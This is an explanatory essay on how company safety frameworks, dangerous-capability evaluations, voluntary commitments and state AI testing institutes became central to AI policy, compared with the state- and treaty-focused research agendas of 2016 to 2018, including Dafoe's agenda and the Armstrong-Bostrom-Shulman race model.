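# How company self-governance and model testing became central to AI policy, and why early research agendas did not expect it

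## The early agendas and the four instruments

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, defined governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. This definition covers the rules a company writes for its own engineers as well as acts of parliament.

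The field took shape between 2016 and 2018, when a few researchers, many of them in or around Oxford, wrote documents listing the questions it should study. They gave most weight to rivalry between great powers, states taking control of AI research, and international agreements. After 2023, the main tools were instead safety policies that companies write for themselves, tests for dangerous abilities, voluntary promises to governments, and state institutes that test AI models. Whether the early researchers missed this depends on what kind of document they were writing and how much foresight one expects of them.

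### AI and its researchers, 2016 to 2018

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the audience at over 200 million and the victory a decade earlier than experts had thought possible. Google reported that tens of millions watched live in China alone. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directed Oxford's research group on AI governance, thought the match was the closest thing yet to a "Sputnik moment" for AI, though mostly in countries where people think highly of Go. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, had pushed the United States into reorganising its technology policy within months.

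AlphaGo could only play Go, and most AI systems of the time were similarly limited. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, it described the abilities of AI as "impressive but narrow". Three years later, the best-known systems were still programs with a single skill. Some labelled images with about 98 percent accuracy, up from 85 percent in 2012, and others beat champions at one video game. There was not yet a general-purpose chatbot that could write a computer program, draft a legal letter and teach chemistry.

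Two organisations matter most for what follows, DeepMind and OpenAI, and DeepMind was much the larger. Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and DeepMind's staff grew from about 100 to over 700, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*. In 2018 DeepMind spent £398 million on staff and lost £470 million, according to company accounts reported in Lanxon (2019), *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory whose donors had pledged $1 billion, of which it expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the first few years. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that it spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, and that almost all its income came from donations. DeepMind's staff costs in 2018 were about nine times OpenAI's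 total spending.

Few people were studying how to govern AI. Most of the group around Dafoe worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre known for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen of us". *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) listed a core team of five full-time researchers with a network of affiliates, and called the field "in its infancy". The larger figure presumably includes some of the affiliates. Dafoe had previously researched the causes of war and peace, and he told Wiblin and Harris that many in the group had read up on the failed attempts after 1945 to put nuclear weapons under international control. People also talked a good deal about an arms race, much of it prompted by Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will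 rule the world. Dafoe pointed out that Putin had apparently said this off the cuff, to students showing him their science projects.

### What a research agenda is

A research agenda lists, and often ranks, the questions a field should study. The fullest early one is Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), which circulated as a draft from July 2017. In the preface, Dafoe describes trying to be comprehensive "in posing questions that could be pivotal" and warns readers not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritize.

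A forecast differs from a research question because it states what will happen and how probable it is, so later events can show it to be wrong. Dafoe's agenda contains a little of both. He cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave roughly a 10 percent chance that AI would be better than humans at every task within ten years, and 25 percent within twenty. He also asked how likely it was, and under what circumstances, that a state would come to treat AI research as a matter of national security, which he called securitisation. He gave no probability for this, so the passage makes no claim that later events could refute.

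Still, agendas give some evidence of what their authors expect, because authors choose which questions to ask and how many pages to give them. Dafoe introduced the questions about international security with the words "potentially most importantly", but this describes their importance, not the likelihood of the events they concern. He said in the preface that a focus on extreme risks did not necessarily mean that such risks were probable; they were often more urgent to anticipate, and markets were less likely to deal with them. A researcher may spend ten pages on a race between great powers because it would be terrible, while thinking that it will not happen.

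Agendas can also influence what a field studies, which forecasts need not do. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes a young field "increasingly structured through various research agendas" and reading lists. If newcomers take their topics from such documents, a question left out may go unstudied for years, which is a loss even if nobody predicted anything false.

### The four instruments

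A governance instrument is a concrete means of steering how AI developers behave, such as a law, a test, a published policy or a promise. The four that became prominent after 2023 all concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the few companies that build them, known as frontier labs.

A company safety framework is a policy that a developer publishes about its own present and future models. It describes levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches one. For instance, a company might commit to holding back any model that can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon until filters against such requests are in place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

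A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. In 2025 several companies ran these tests on new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues make clear that the tests had not established that the models were dangerous, but the uncertainty was enough for the companies to add safeguards when they released them.

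Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies, usually made at a government's prompting, with no legal penalty for breach. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release and to let outside experts take part. A company that broke these promises would risk embarrassment and a less friendly government.

Governments have also set up their own AI institutes to study and test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Institute staff might examine a company's new model before its public release to find out, for example, how well it can break into computer networks.

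The four often work together. A company promises a government that it will have a framework, the framework calls for a test, and a state institute runs part of the test. They still differ in who holds the power. Under regulation, the state writes rules that bind companies whether or not they agree, and penalizes those that break them. A company that governs itself writes and applies its own rules, with or without outside checks, and can rewrite them. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but it did not need the legislature's vote or regulator's consent that changing a legal rule would have required.

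Self-governance of this sort began before 2023. By April 2018 OpenAI had published a Charter with an unusual promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter gives no outside body the power to decide whether a rival qualifies, or to act if OpenAI decides that none does. An organisation's stated purpose can also change. OpenAI has since restructured, and Fortune (2026) found that it changed its mission statement six times over nine tax filings, and that the statement in the last filing no longer mentions safety. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve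 the same goal.

Only one of the four instruments, the company framework, is self-governance in the plain sense. Tests can serve a company's own policy or a legal duty equally well. A government institute is part of the state, but it can block the release of a model it tests only if a law gives it that power. Bengio and colleagues reported that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of them legal requirements.

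### Three levels of foresight

An author in 2017 might have foreseen an instrument to one of three degrees. The lowest is to have asked a question that leads to the instrument. The next is to have identified the instrument itself, even if under a different name. The highest, which takes much more foresight, is to have expected it to become one of the main ways of governing AI.

An invented case shows why the level matters. Imagine a sixty-page agenda from 2017. On page 12 the author asks how outsiders could learn what an AI system is able to do. One sentence on page 40 suggests that governments might set up a laboratory to test AI systems before sale, much as they crash-test cars. Thirty other pages deal with a treaty between the United States and China, which the author calls the most likely way for AI to come under control. The agenda includes both the question and the instrument behind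 the AI Security Institute, but the author expected a treaty to bring AI under control. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the author foresaw the institute without either misreading the agenda, if one looked for mentions of testing laboratories and the other looked for where the author would have sent money and people.

This scale can be unfair at both ends. Anyone who writes a long list of questions can easily get credit for asking about an instrument, and Dafoe set out to write a comprehensive list. But an author who declines to forecast can hardly get credit for expecting an instrument to be central. Not expecting it should count against an author only if they expected something else, as the invented author expected a treaty, and real agendas seldom state such a clear expectation.

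It is puzzling that people who had thought about governing advanced AI for longer than almost anyone focused so heavily on states and treaties, when company policies and model tests became central. But they may have paid more attention to companies than this suggests. Dafoe opened his agenda's main scenario inside "a leading AI lab" that expects profound progress within 6 to 24 months, and he briefly noted that several AI companies had already introduced measures to govern themselves.

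A closer match to later policy comes from outside the agendas. On 18 April 2018 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) proposed that the government might empower one agency to be "the pre-eminent measurer of AI" and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. The American institute that now tests frontier models is part of NIST. Clark also wanted researchers, companies and policymakers to agree on norms first, which could later "become templates for law".

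Measurement was one of Clark's three main recommendations, but he was thinking mostly of tracking AI's progress and economic effects through public competitions and shared data. He hardly considered checking a particular company's model for dangerous abilities before release. He also spoke for a developer, and developers have reason to prefer norms to what he called "reactive regulation". His testimony was not a research agenda, so whether early researchers foresaw how policy would develop depends partly on whether one counts people like him among them.

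The premise may also overstate how far companies and testers displaced the state. Governments arranged the voluntary commitments and pay for the institutes, and some have begun to legislate. If states take firmer control of AI development, the early agendas' attention to them will look better than it did in 2023. Dafoe thought AI likely to surpass people at most important tasks "within this century", and only eight years have passed since he published.

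## What the agendas of 2016 to 2018 expected

Dafoe's 53-page agenda discusses states mostly in its six or seven pages on international security. Its longest part is about technology.

### How Dafoe divided the field

He compared his three-part scheme to building a new city. The builders need to know the price and strength of steel, which stands for the "technical landscape" of AI. They need to understand what developers, residents and businesses each want and where they will clash, which he called "AI politics". They also need a master plan of the best city they could build together, which he called "AI ideal governance".

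| Part | Pages | Main subjects | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and overview | 5–14 | Why AI governance matters | Labs, firms and governments |
| Technical landscape | 15–33 | Possible abilities of AI, forecasting, AI safety | Researchers and developers |
| Domestic and mass politics | 34–39 | Surveillance, inequality, jobs, public opinion | Governments and citizens |
| International political economy | 39–41 | Who gets the wealth from AI | Firms and states |
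| International security | 41–47 | State control, races, agreements | States |
| Ideal governance | 48–51 | Shared values, long-run institutions | Future global bodies |
| Appendix | 52–53 | How to choose good forecasting questions | Forecasters |

States matter more in the agenda than their share of the pages suggests. Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe, and governments would cause two of them, by building a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow or by fighting a war between great powers. Another is superhuman AI with the wrong values, which he thought much more likely if "labs and countries are racing". The last is that everyone slowly gives up what they value to stay competitive.

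Dafoe emphasized international politics more in his talks. In 2017 he spoke at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The talk's summary states that superhuman AI "will transform international politics" and calls for research on "AI grand strategy". The abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk he gave at CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, singles out "an international arms race" as a danger to overcome. An abstract has room for only one or two dangers, so this choice is a fair sign of what he most wanted listeners to remember.

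Dafoe's agenda treats firms mainly as owners of wealth. He noted that a firm with better AI attracts more customers, whose data then improve its AI, and that an AI service costs a lot to build but little to supply to one more person. He thought this could produce an international oligopoly, with a few firms capturing most of the value. This was a good guess about the industry's structure, but he used it to ask who would get the money and how states would respond, for example by taxing the winners or building up "national champions" of their own. China had already shut out Google and Facebook. Apart from a footnote on self-governance, he did not ask how the dominant firms might control the dangers of their own products.

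Ordinary regulation gets less than a page. He worried that a sudden swing in public opinion would lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation", and asked whether politicians would start to campaign on regulating or taxing AI companies. He also thought that domestic politics would matter less if artificial general intelligence arrived within ten years, which gave readers who expected it that soon a reason to skip the pages closest to everyday lawmaking.

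### From military value to international agreements

Dafoe's argument about states, spread across pages 9 to 10 and 41 to 47, has four stages: AI acquires strategic value, states take control of it, they race, and they then need agreements to stop racing.

He wrote that AI might upset the balance between armed states by making nuclear forces easier to destroy before they can retaliate, favouring attack over defence, or speeding up a crisis until leaders lose control of it. On page 10 he added that "even the mere perception" of such potential could shift AI leadership to governments and start a massively funded race.

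He went a little further on page 41, advising that research on the economics of AI would be most useful while AI gave no strategic military benefit. After that, he thought, "the logic of international security will likely dominate" economic questions, or strongly influence them. The word "likely" makes this the agenda's nearest thing to a forecast about states, though it still depends on AI first giving a military advantage. It is also not a prediction that governments will run AI research, because a government could put security first by, say, restricting computer chip exports while leaving every laboratory in private hands.

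Dafoe suggested that voters might push a government into taking control of AI, and gave Sputnik as an example. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress beforehand, and President Eisenhower's administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite mattered little. The government reorganised technology policy anyway. An AI "Sputnik moment" could have the same effect on a government that would rather leave AI to companies.

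In 2018 researchers published most basic AI work openly. Dafoe asked what legal and other tools a state might use to close it off and bring AI companies under control (pp. 42–43). He also asked how companies would regard their government's involvement and what they could do about it. He saw an argument for secrecy, too. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, then a leader who keeps its discoveries secret may make the world safer. That argument applies to companies as well as states.

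Dafoe defined a race as a contest with large gains from being ahead of others. Those gains tempt racers to give up safety, transparency or even democracy for a better chance of winning. He took this so seriously because he thought safety might require little more than great caution before deploying a powerful system, and racing discourages that caution. No racer can easily slow down alone, so he turned to rules that all of them might accept.

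Dafoe did not give probabilities for these stages. If the first of the four had a 70 percent chance, and each later stage had a 70 percent chance once the one before it had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 24 percent chance. Someone could therefore think each step more likely than not, spend most of their career working on the sequence, and still expect it to stop before the end. Some stages can also happen without the others. Companies can race each other with no state involved, and a government that merged its country's laboratories would end the domestic race but might make the international one worse.

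### Treaties and international bodies

Dafoe arranged the possible solutions by how formal they are, from unwritten norms through loose agreements and treaties to permanent institutions. On pages 46 and 47 he described four models for an international body, each with more power than the one before:

- A safety agency would write and administer common standards. He called this "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", and thought it crucial because countries cannot keep to an agreement unless they know what counts as keeping to it.
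- A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also check compliance and rule on breaches. Member states would then be free to punish the offender with sanctions.
- A stronger body would have the means to enforce its own rulings.
- An "Atomic Development Authority" for AI would develop the dangerous technology itself. It would have a monopoly and stand sufficiently outside the control of the great powers.

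The last model is named after one of the failed post-war attempts at international nuclear control, a set of American proposals from 1946 that the Soviet Union did not accept. Dafoe listed their failure as something to learn from, along with the success of the arms control efforts behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He asked how likely it was that great powers would ever give up enough power to a global body, and left the question open.

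He was also fairly doubtful that AI suited treaties. He listed six conditions that make cooperation more likely. The first two are that both parties see a strong interest in agreeing and that they trust each other. The other four are that they agree on what compliance means, that compliance is easy to verify, that a country does not lose too much if another cheats, and that cheating brings little gain. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on those four, but might do better on the first two, partly because China and the West then had "a relatively cooperative relationship" compared with the parties to earlier arms races. That judgement now looks wrong. Still, his doubts about verification and cheating show that he did not simply assume treaties would come. He thought the world might badly need them, and wanted people to find out whether they were possible.

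### The passages about companies

The agenda's opening scenario, on page 6, involves a lab but no government. The lab believes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research, but nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe then listed who would need advice, putting AI labs first, before governments, charities and the public. Companies later wrote their safety frameworks for a similar situation, though Dafoe did not suggest that the lab should have such a policy.

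A passage on pages 31 and 32 bears more directly on how much the world would need states. In it, Dafoe set out several views of how much it costs to make an advanced AI system safe. On the "easy" view, preventing catastrophe costs between 1 and 10 percent of the price of developing the system. On the "medium" view it costs between 10 and 100 percent, and the outcome depends on whether companies have good reasons to pay. They may already have them, just as bridge builders have reason to keep their bridges from falling down, or they may have them only after a few accidents have led to lawsuits, angry customers and regulation. They may also put profit and power ahead of caution. On the "hard" view, which likens the task to a moon landing without a single test launch, safety costs more than everything else put together.

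Dafoe himself concluded that if safety takes away little performance, and a small lead over rivals brings little reward, the world "will not have to resort to radical institutional innovation". His case for powerful international bodies therefore depended partly on how much performance safety would take away, which nobody knew in 2018. If both conditions held, sensible company policies and ordinary liability law might provide most of the governance needed. This is the strongest evidence against reading the agenda as a prediction of state control. Still, Dafoe did not have much trust in companies. To explain how an AI might pursue the wrong goal, he compared it to firms that pursue profit at others' expense, and his examples included Enron's fraudulent accounts and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

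These writers were in contact with people at the companies, so a lack of contact would not explain any neglect of company self-governance in the agendas. Dafoe especially thanked Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, for his part in the agenda. Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind for help with a paper on openness, and Jack Clark commented on a paper that Bostrom and Dafoe wrote with a colleague.

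### A model of an AI race

Dafoe cited a short mathematical paper from his own institute for the claim that racing makes people careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

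Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is high, teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

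Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If two teams both start with total safety, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.01 on average. It also accepts an extra 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005 on average. The team is better off overall with lower safety, and the other team has the same reason to lower its own.

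Both teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at *s* = 0.5. The race then has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, so a win is worth only 0.5, and a further cut of 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. Each team can expect a result worth 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed fully safe, but neither team could have avoided this alone.

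In general, safety in this case is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is total safety. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two. This is why the paper's main remedies are building trust and merging teams.

In the model, disaster is more likely when the two teams can see each other's capabilities, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *µ* = 1, the average lead is one third, so average safety is also one third and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent. This raises a problem for later policy, which relies on companies measuring and publishing what their models can do, because a company that learns that a rival is just behind it may cut its safety work short.

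The players in Armstrong and colleagues' model are called "teams", which could be DeepMind and OpenAI or the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues wrote of building trust "between nations and groups". Dafoe asked separately what difference it would make if the leading team were a state or had close support from one. The model therefore supports a worry about competing companies as much as one about competing governments, and reading it as a model of great powers adds an assumption it does not contain.

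The percentages are illustrations, since nobody had measured the enmity between two laboratories, and they depend heavily on simplifying assumptions. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *ai arms race*, one commenter argued that developers might need some safety just to make their systems work in the real world, so precautions would not always slow them down. Someone in the same discussion suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator able to hold both teams to *s* = 0.9 would cut the risk in the two-team example from 50 to 10 percent. Dafoe was unsure that close races are always the most dangerous, and pointed to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

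### Openness and superintelligence

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argued that publishing research could make the race to build AI closer. If everyone can use the same methods and code, more developers will be near the lead when someone is about to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a close race, the leader may be overtaken by a less careful team if, for example, it needs six more months to make its system controllable, or if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

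Bostrom discussed state control directly, and found that openness could make it more or less likely. If developers are open about what their systems can do, a government can see when and where to step in, which makes it more likely to nationalise the leading projects. Publishing science and code spreads AI development across more groups and countries, so it is harder for any one government to take control. He did not say which effect would be larger, or how likely nationalisation would be without either. He was also unsure whether government control would be good, since that depends on who would control the AI otherwise.

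Bostrom's suggestions were mostly for developers, who could own shares in each other, do joint research, promise to collaborate, or endorse the principle that people should develop advanced AI only for the common good. He also favoured letting outsiders work on a project's safety and supervise its plans. These ideas are closer to the voluntary commitments of 2023 than anything in Dafoe's pages on treaties is, although Bostrom wanted them mainly to make rivals trust each other, so that losing the race would seem less terrible. In slides from January of the same year, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now" and, later, pooling research among "trusted leading groups". These groups, like the teams in the race model, could be laboratories or governments.

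Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn took a longer view in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), which they first drafted in 2016 and had nearly finished by 2018. They assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence was coming, and asked how that prospect should change people's existing priorities, whatever those were. For example, if a country became so rich that 0.1 percent of its income could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, it would matter enormously that it gave 0.1 percent rather than nothing, and much less whether it gave 1 percent or 10.

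Some of what Bostrom and colleagues wanted went well beyond a treaty. They wanted someone to be able to stop a global catastrophe in time if countries could not cooperate to prevent it. This might mean a single authority over the whole world, intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. They also thought it might be desirable to impose global arrangements much faster than states normally negotiate and ratify treaties.

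The paper's definition of governance also includes norms and arrangements from AI firms, investors and non-profit groups, and the paper proposes judging private plans by the same standards as official ones. An earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, addressed firms and investors as well as states. But the paper left concrete proposals to later research. A company safety framework would have fitted its definition in 2018, but the paper gave readers no reason to expect one.

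### National security and AI nationalism

Other works of 2017 and 2018 deal with single stages of Dafoe's chain. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, covers strategic value. It argues that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology did, and that the United States should keep its technological lead while supporting peaceful uses and reducing the risk of catastrophe. It is more conventional than Dafoe's document in that it advises one government, and it therefore treats that government as the main actor.

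Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried more about how people described AI development. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they warned that calling it a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. This was awkward for a field that wrote so much about races, because a researcher who warns a government about an arms race may also lead it to think it should win one. Dafoe cited their paper on the harm this language does and asked how far politicians and the public already thought in these terms, though he continued to use the word "race" himself.

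The investor Ian Hogarth made the clearest forecast in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, predicting that continued rapid progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics. Later events could support or refute this prediction, unlike most of what Dafoe wrote about states. It could also come true more easily than a prediction of state control, because a government can subsidise its AI companies and protect them from foreign buyers without telling them what to research. Dafoe cited the essay two months later but made a weaker claim, that countries' fears of missing out on the profits from AI "could lead to" AI nationalism.

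## Early arguments for company leadership and testing

In 2018, the year Dafoe published his agenda, Jade Leung, a researcher in the same Oxford group, argued that AI companies should lead on governance and that states were poorly suited to it. Leung was speaking at a conference on effective altruism, and the transcript appeared the next year as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019).

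### Leung's three premises

Leung defined governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer people towards solving a shared problem on a global scale. Governance includes setting rules, agreeing on common measurements, getting commitments from those involved and checking that they keep them. A company can do much of this as well as a parliament can.

Her first premise was that states are badly equipped to lead while the rules for AI are still taking shape. She accepted the usual reasons for relying on states. Only they can pass laws, most people regard them as the only legitimate political authorities, and they have an explicit duty to provide public goods that nobody else will. But a government has little control over problems that cross its borders. Legislators also write laws as if technology stood still, so the laws soon become outdated. She thought governments knew too little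 about technology to judge where AI was heading, so they would either restrict it early out of fear or do too little too late.

The second premise was that private AI labs are better placed. They make most of the breakthroughs, so they see what is coming before anyone else and have the experts to interpret it. They also recruit and sell worldwide, which gives them practice working under many sets of local rules.

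Leung spent longest on her third premise, that labs have reasons to act in the public interest. She assumed only that companies pursue profit, and argued that harmful behaviour can be expensive. In American biotechnology, export controls and blanket bans on some products had cost firms a lot of money, and a company might prevent such rules by reducing the harm on its own. Public anger also costs companies money, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently faced protests from the public and their own employees over their uses of AI. Companies also need functioning markets and stable societies, so the most far-sighted of them should want to avoid a catastrophe.

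She gave two examples of companies acting before governments. Most American firms that make DNA to order were screening orders for signs of malicious use a couple of years before this became US policy. In cryptography, IBM and the security firm RSA did much of the early work to bring strong encryption to market, and their methods largely became American standards and then spread abroad.

Both examples show that company practice can turn into public policy, but these practices were fairly easy for companies to adopt. Encryption firms were selling security, so better security improved their product. DNA firms only had to turn away a few suspicious customers. A safety framework might require an AI company to hold back its most valuable product while a rival releases its own, which neither group of firms had to do.

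### Objections to company leadership

The first and third premises are in tension, because the less capable governments are of regulating AI, the less reason companies have to try to prevent regulation. Suppose a company sees a 20 percent chance of a law that would cost it $500 million, and believes that a $30 million safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would cut the expected cost of the law from $100 million to $50 million, so it is worth paying for. If the chance of the law is only 4 percent, the same programme would cut the expected cost by only $10 million, so it is not worth paying for.

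Leung could reply that a frightened government may rush through a very expensive law, or that public opinion can put pressure on companies instead. But she admitted that public pressure sometimes fails, because it works only if it affects a company's profits. She said that some companies care about safety and ethics, while others do not and "can get away with it".

One questioner asked why anyone should trust companies with the largest problems when they had not yet fixed biased algorithms. Leung replied that the companies had probably not faced enough pressure, and that pressure is hard to apply while researchers still disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. She concluded that people needed shared definitions and measurements first. Her argument supports testing as much as company leadership, since customers and employees cannot punish a company for a danger that nobody can measure.

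Another questioner pointed out that AI labs are not democratic. Leung thought it might be worth giving up some democratic control for faster and better-designed rules. She was also reassured that only a few labs mattered, because outsiders could try to persuade their founders one by one. But she did not know what people could do if a lab then behaved badly, and asked anyone with a solution to tell her.

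She wanted companies to go first and others to follow, in a system led by the private sector but "publicly engaged and publicly accountable". Companies cannot pass laws, and she thought independent groups would often have to check whether companies were keeping their promises.

The talk also drew objections online. One reader thought she had made a straw man of regulation. A government can set broad principles and let experts work out the details, require companies to show that they have taken suitable precautions without specifying which ones, or make senior managers legally responsible. The reader thought that Britain's regulators of fertility treatment and nuclear power already used such methods well.

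Another reader thought Leung had conceded too much to states. On this view, a company earns a say in setting standards when customers freely choose it for its expertise, as a large shipping company has a good claim to help standardise ports. The comparison is weaker for advanced AI because an accident could harm people who never chose the company's product.

Looking back two or three years later, a colleague in the Oxford group found the talk's first two premises less convincing. By then the European Commission had proposed a broad AI law, and people had a better idea of which policies made sense. Companies still seemed well placed to develop technical standards that might later inform legislation, but not to decide, for example, how to update competition law. The colleague accepted that companies had some reasons to behave well but was unsure these outweighed their other interests.

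Leung also treated governments' lack of expertise as more or less permanent. But governments can hire people who understand AI. Britain did so for its AI institute, and Leung was one of the people it hired.

### Companies and measurement in Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe wrote much more about states than about companies, but in a footnote to his discussion of international security (footnote 101, page 42), he suggested studying how private companies have governed themselves across borders, and why some of these efforts succeeded and others failed. He attached the footnote to a sentence about AI's near-term security problems, whose solutions he thought might become a foundation for solving much larger ones. So he thought company self-governance might have some bearing on the most serious risks. The footnote contains only two sentences and a reference to a colleague's reading list.

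On page 22, he asked which AI capabilities researchers should track, and whether they could find measures that follow or predict "transformative capabilities", which could radically change people's welfare, wealth or power. He wanted these measurements for each important organisation and country, and noted that researchers were especially keen to understand China. In an appendix on forecasting, he gave examples of security capabilities to watch for, including powerful AI for cyberattacks.

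Companies and governments now test models for that ability. But Dafoe wanted the measurements mainly to forecast AI progress and to learn who was ahead. A company that uses a test to decide whether to release a model has to know what that particular model can do, and it must decide beforehand which result would be bad enough to delay the release.

Dafoe also asked, on page 11, how far outsiders could observe whether an AI system was safe. He thought they would need to do this to oversee developers without being too intrusive, or to verify an agreement between developers. Inspectors who can see everything may also learn a company's secrets. On page 33 he wondered whether developers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could check the objectives without learning how the company had made the system so capable. Later testers mostly examined capabilities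 instead, but the same problem remains because outside testers still need more access than a company may want to give.

### Assessing risks and restricting access

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) made the most detailed early proposals for AI developers. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors included Dafoe, Clark and Amodei. They considered only deliberate misuse, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They called reckless races between developers important and urgent but left them out. This narrow scope probably explains much of why the report said more than Dafoe's agenda about what a laboratory should do before it publishes its work.

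Brundage and colleagues suggested pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers would consider what harm a new capability could do if it became widely available, and then decide how much to publish. They might publish a vague description, an outline of the program, or the full code with a trained model and instructions. The more they publish, the less skill others need to reproduce the work, which helps both honest researchers and criminals. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice. Fraudsters would want it, but so might security researchers testing a company's defences.

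A company safety framework applies similar reasoning to a whole model, but the company sets its thresholds in advance. Brundage and colleagues asked whether anyone could say in advance, with high confidence, what sorts of capabilities were "ripe for abuse". They did not answer the question, and thought formal risk assessments might still be premature.

They also discussed "central access licensing", in which customers use an AI system on the provider's computers and never receive its code. Companies already sold image recognition this way. The provider can ban harmful uses in its terms and limit how fast anyone uses the system, which makes large-scale misuse, such as sending personalised scam emails to a million people, slow or expensive. The four later instruments partly depend on central access, because a company that discovers a new danger in its model can add safeguards or withdraw it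 only if other people do not already have copies.

With central access, an attacker may be able to reconstruct a model from its answers, and the provider gains a great deal of power. Some people at the workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. An alternative was to share the most hazardous capabilities only among trusted organisations. These would need good security and might have to accept random inspections by each other or by an outside agency they had all agreed on.

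Brundage and colleagues presented most of these ideas as research questions. They were firmer about red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and wanted AI developers to prioritize using it extensively. They also suggested exercises to find out how much skill people need to carry out certain cyberattacks, including ones that use AI, which is close to what a dangerous-capability evaluation measures. They were unsure who should run these exercises and whether the exercises would catch most of the serious problems.

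Brundage and colleagues also expected developers and regulators to increasingly recognise that AI could be used for both good and bad ends, and expected access to powerful systems to become more limited. They were right about access for most of the leading companies, which now sell access to their best models without releasing the models themselves. But they did not say whether companies or governments would impose most of the limits.

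### Promises made by companies

Companies were making joint promises before Dafoe drafted his agenda. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) presented it on DeepMind's behalf as a way to develop best practices and new kinds of accountability. Fortune (2016) reported that each founding company would have a seat on the ten-member board and that the group did not intend to lobby governments.

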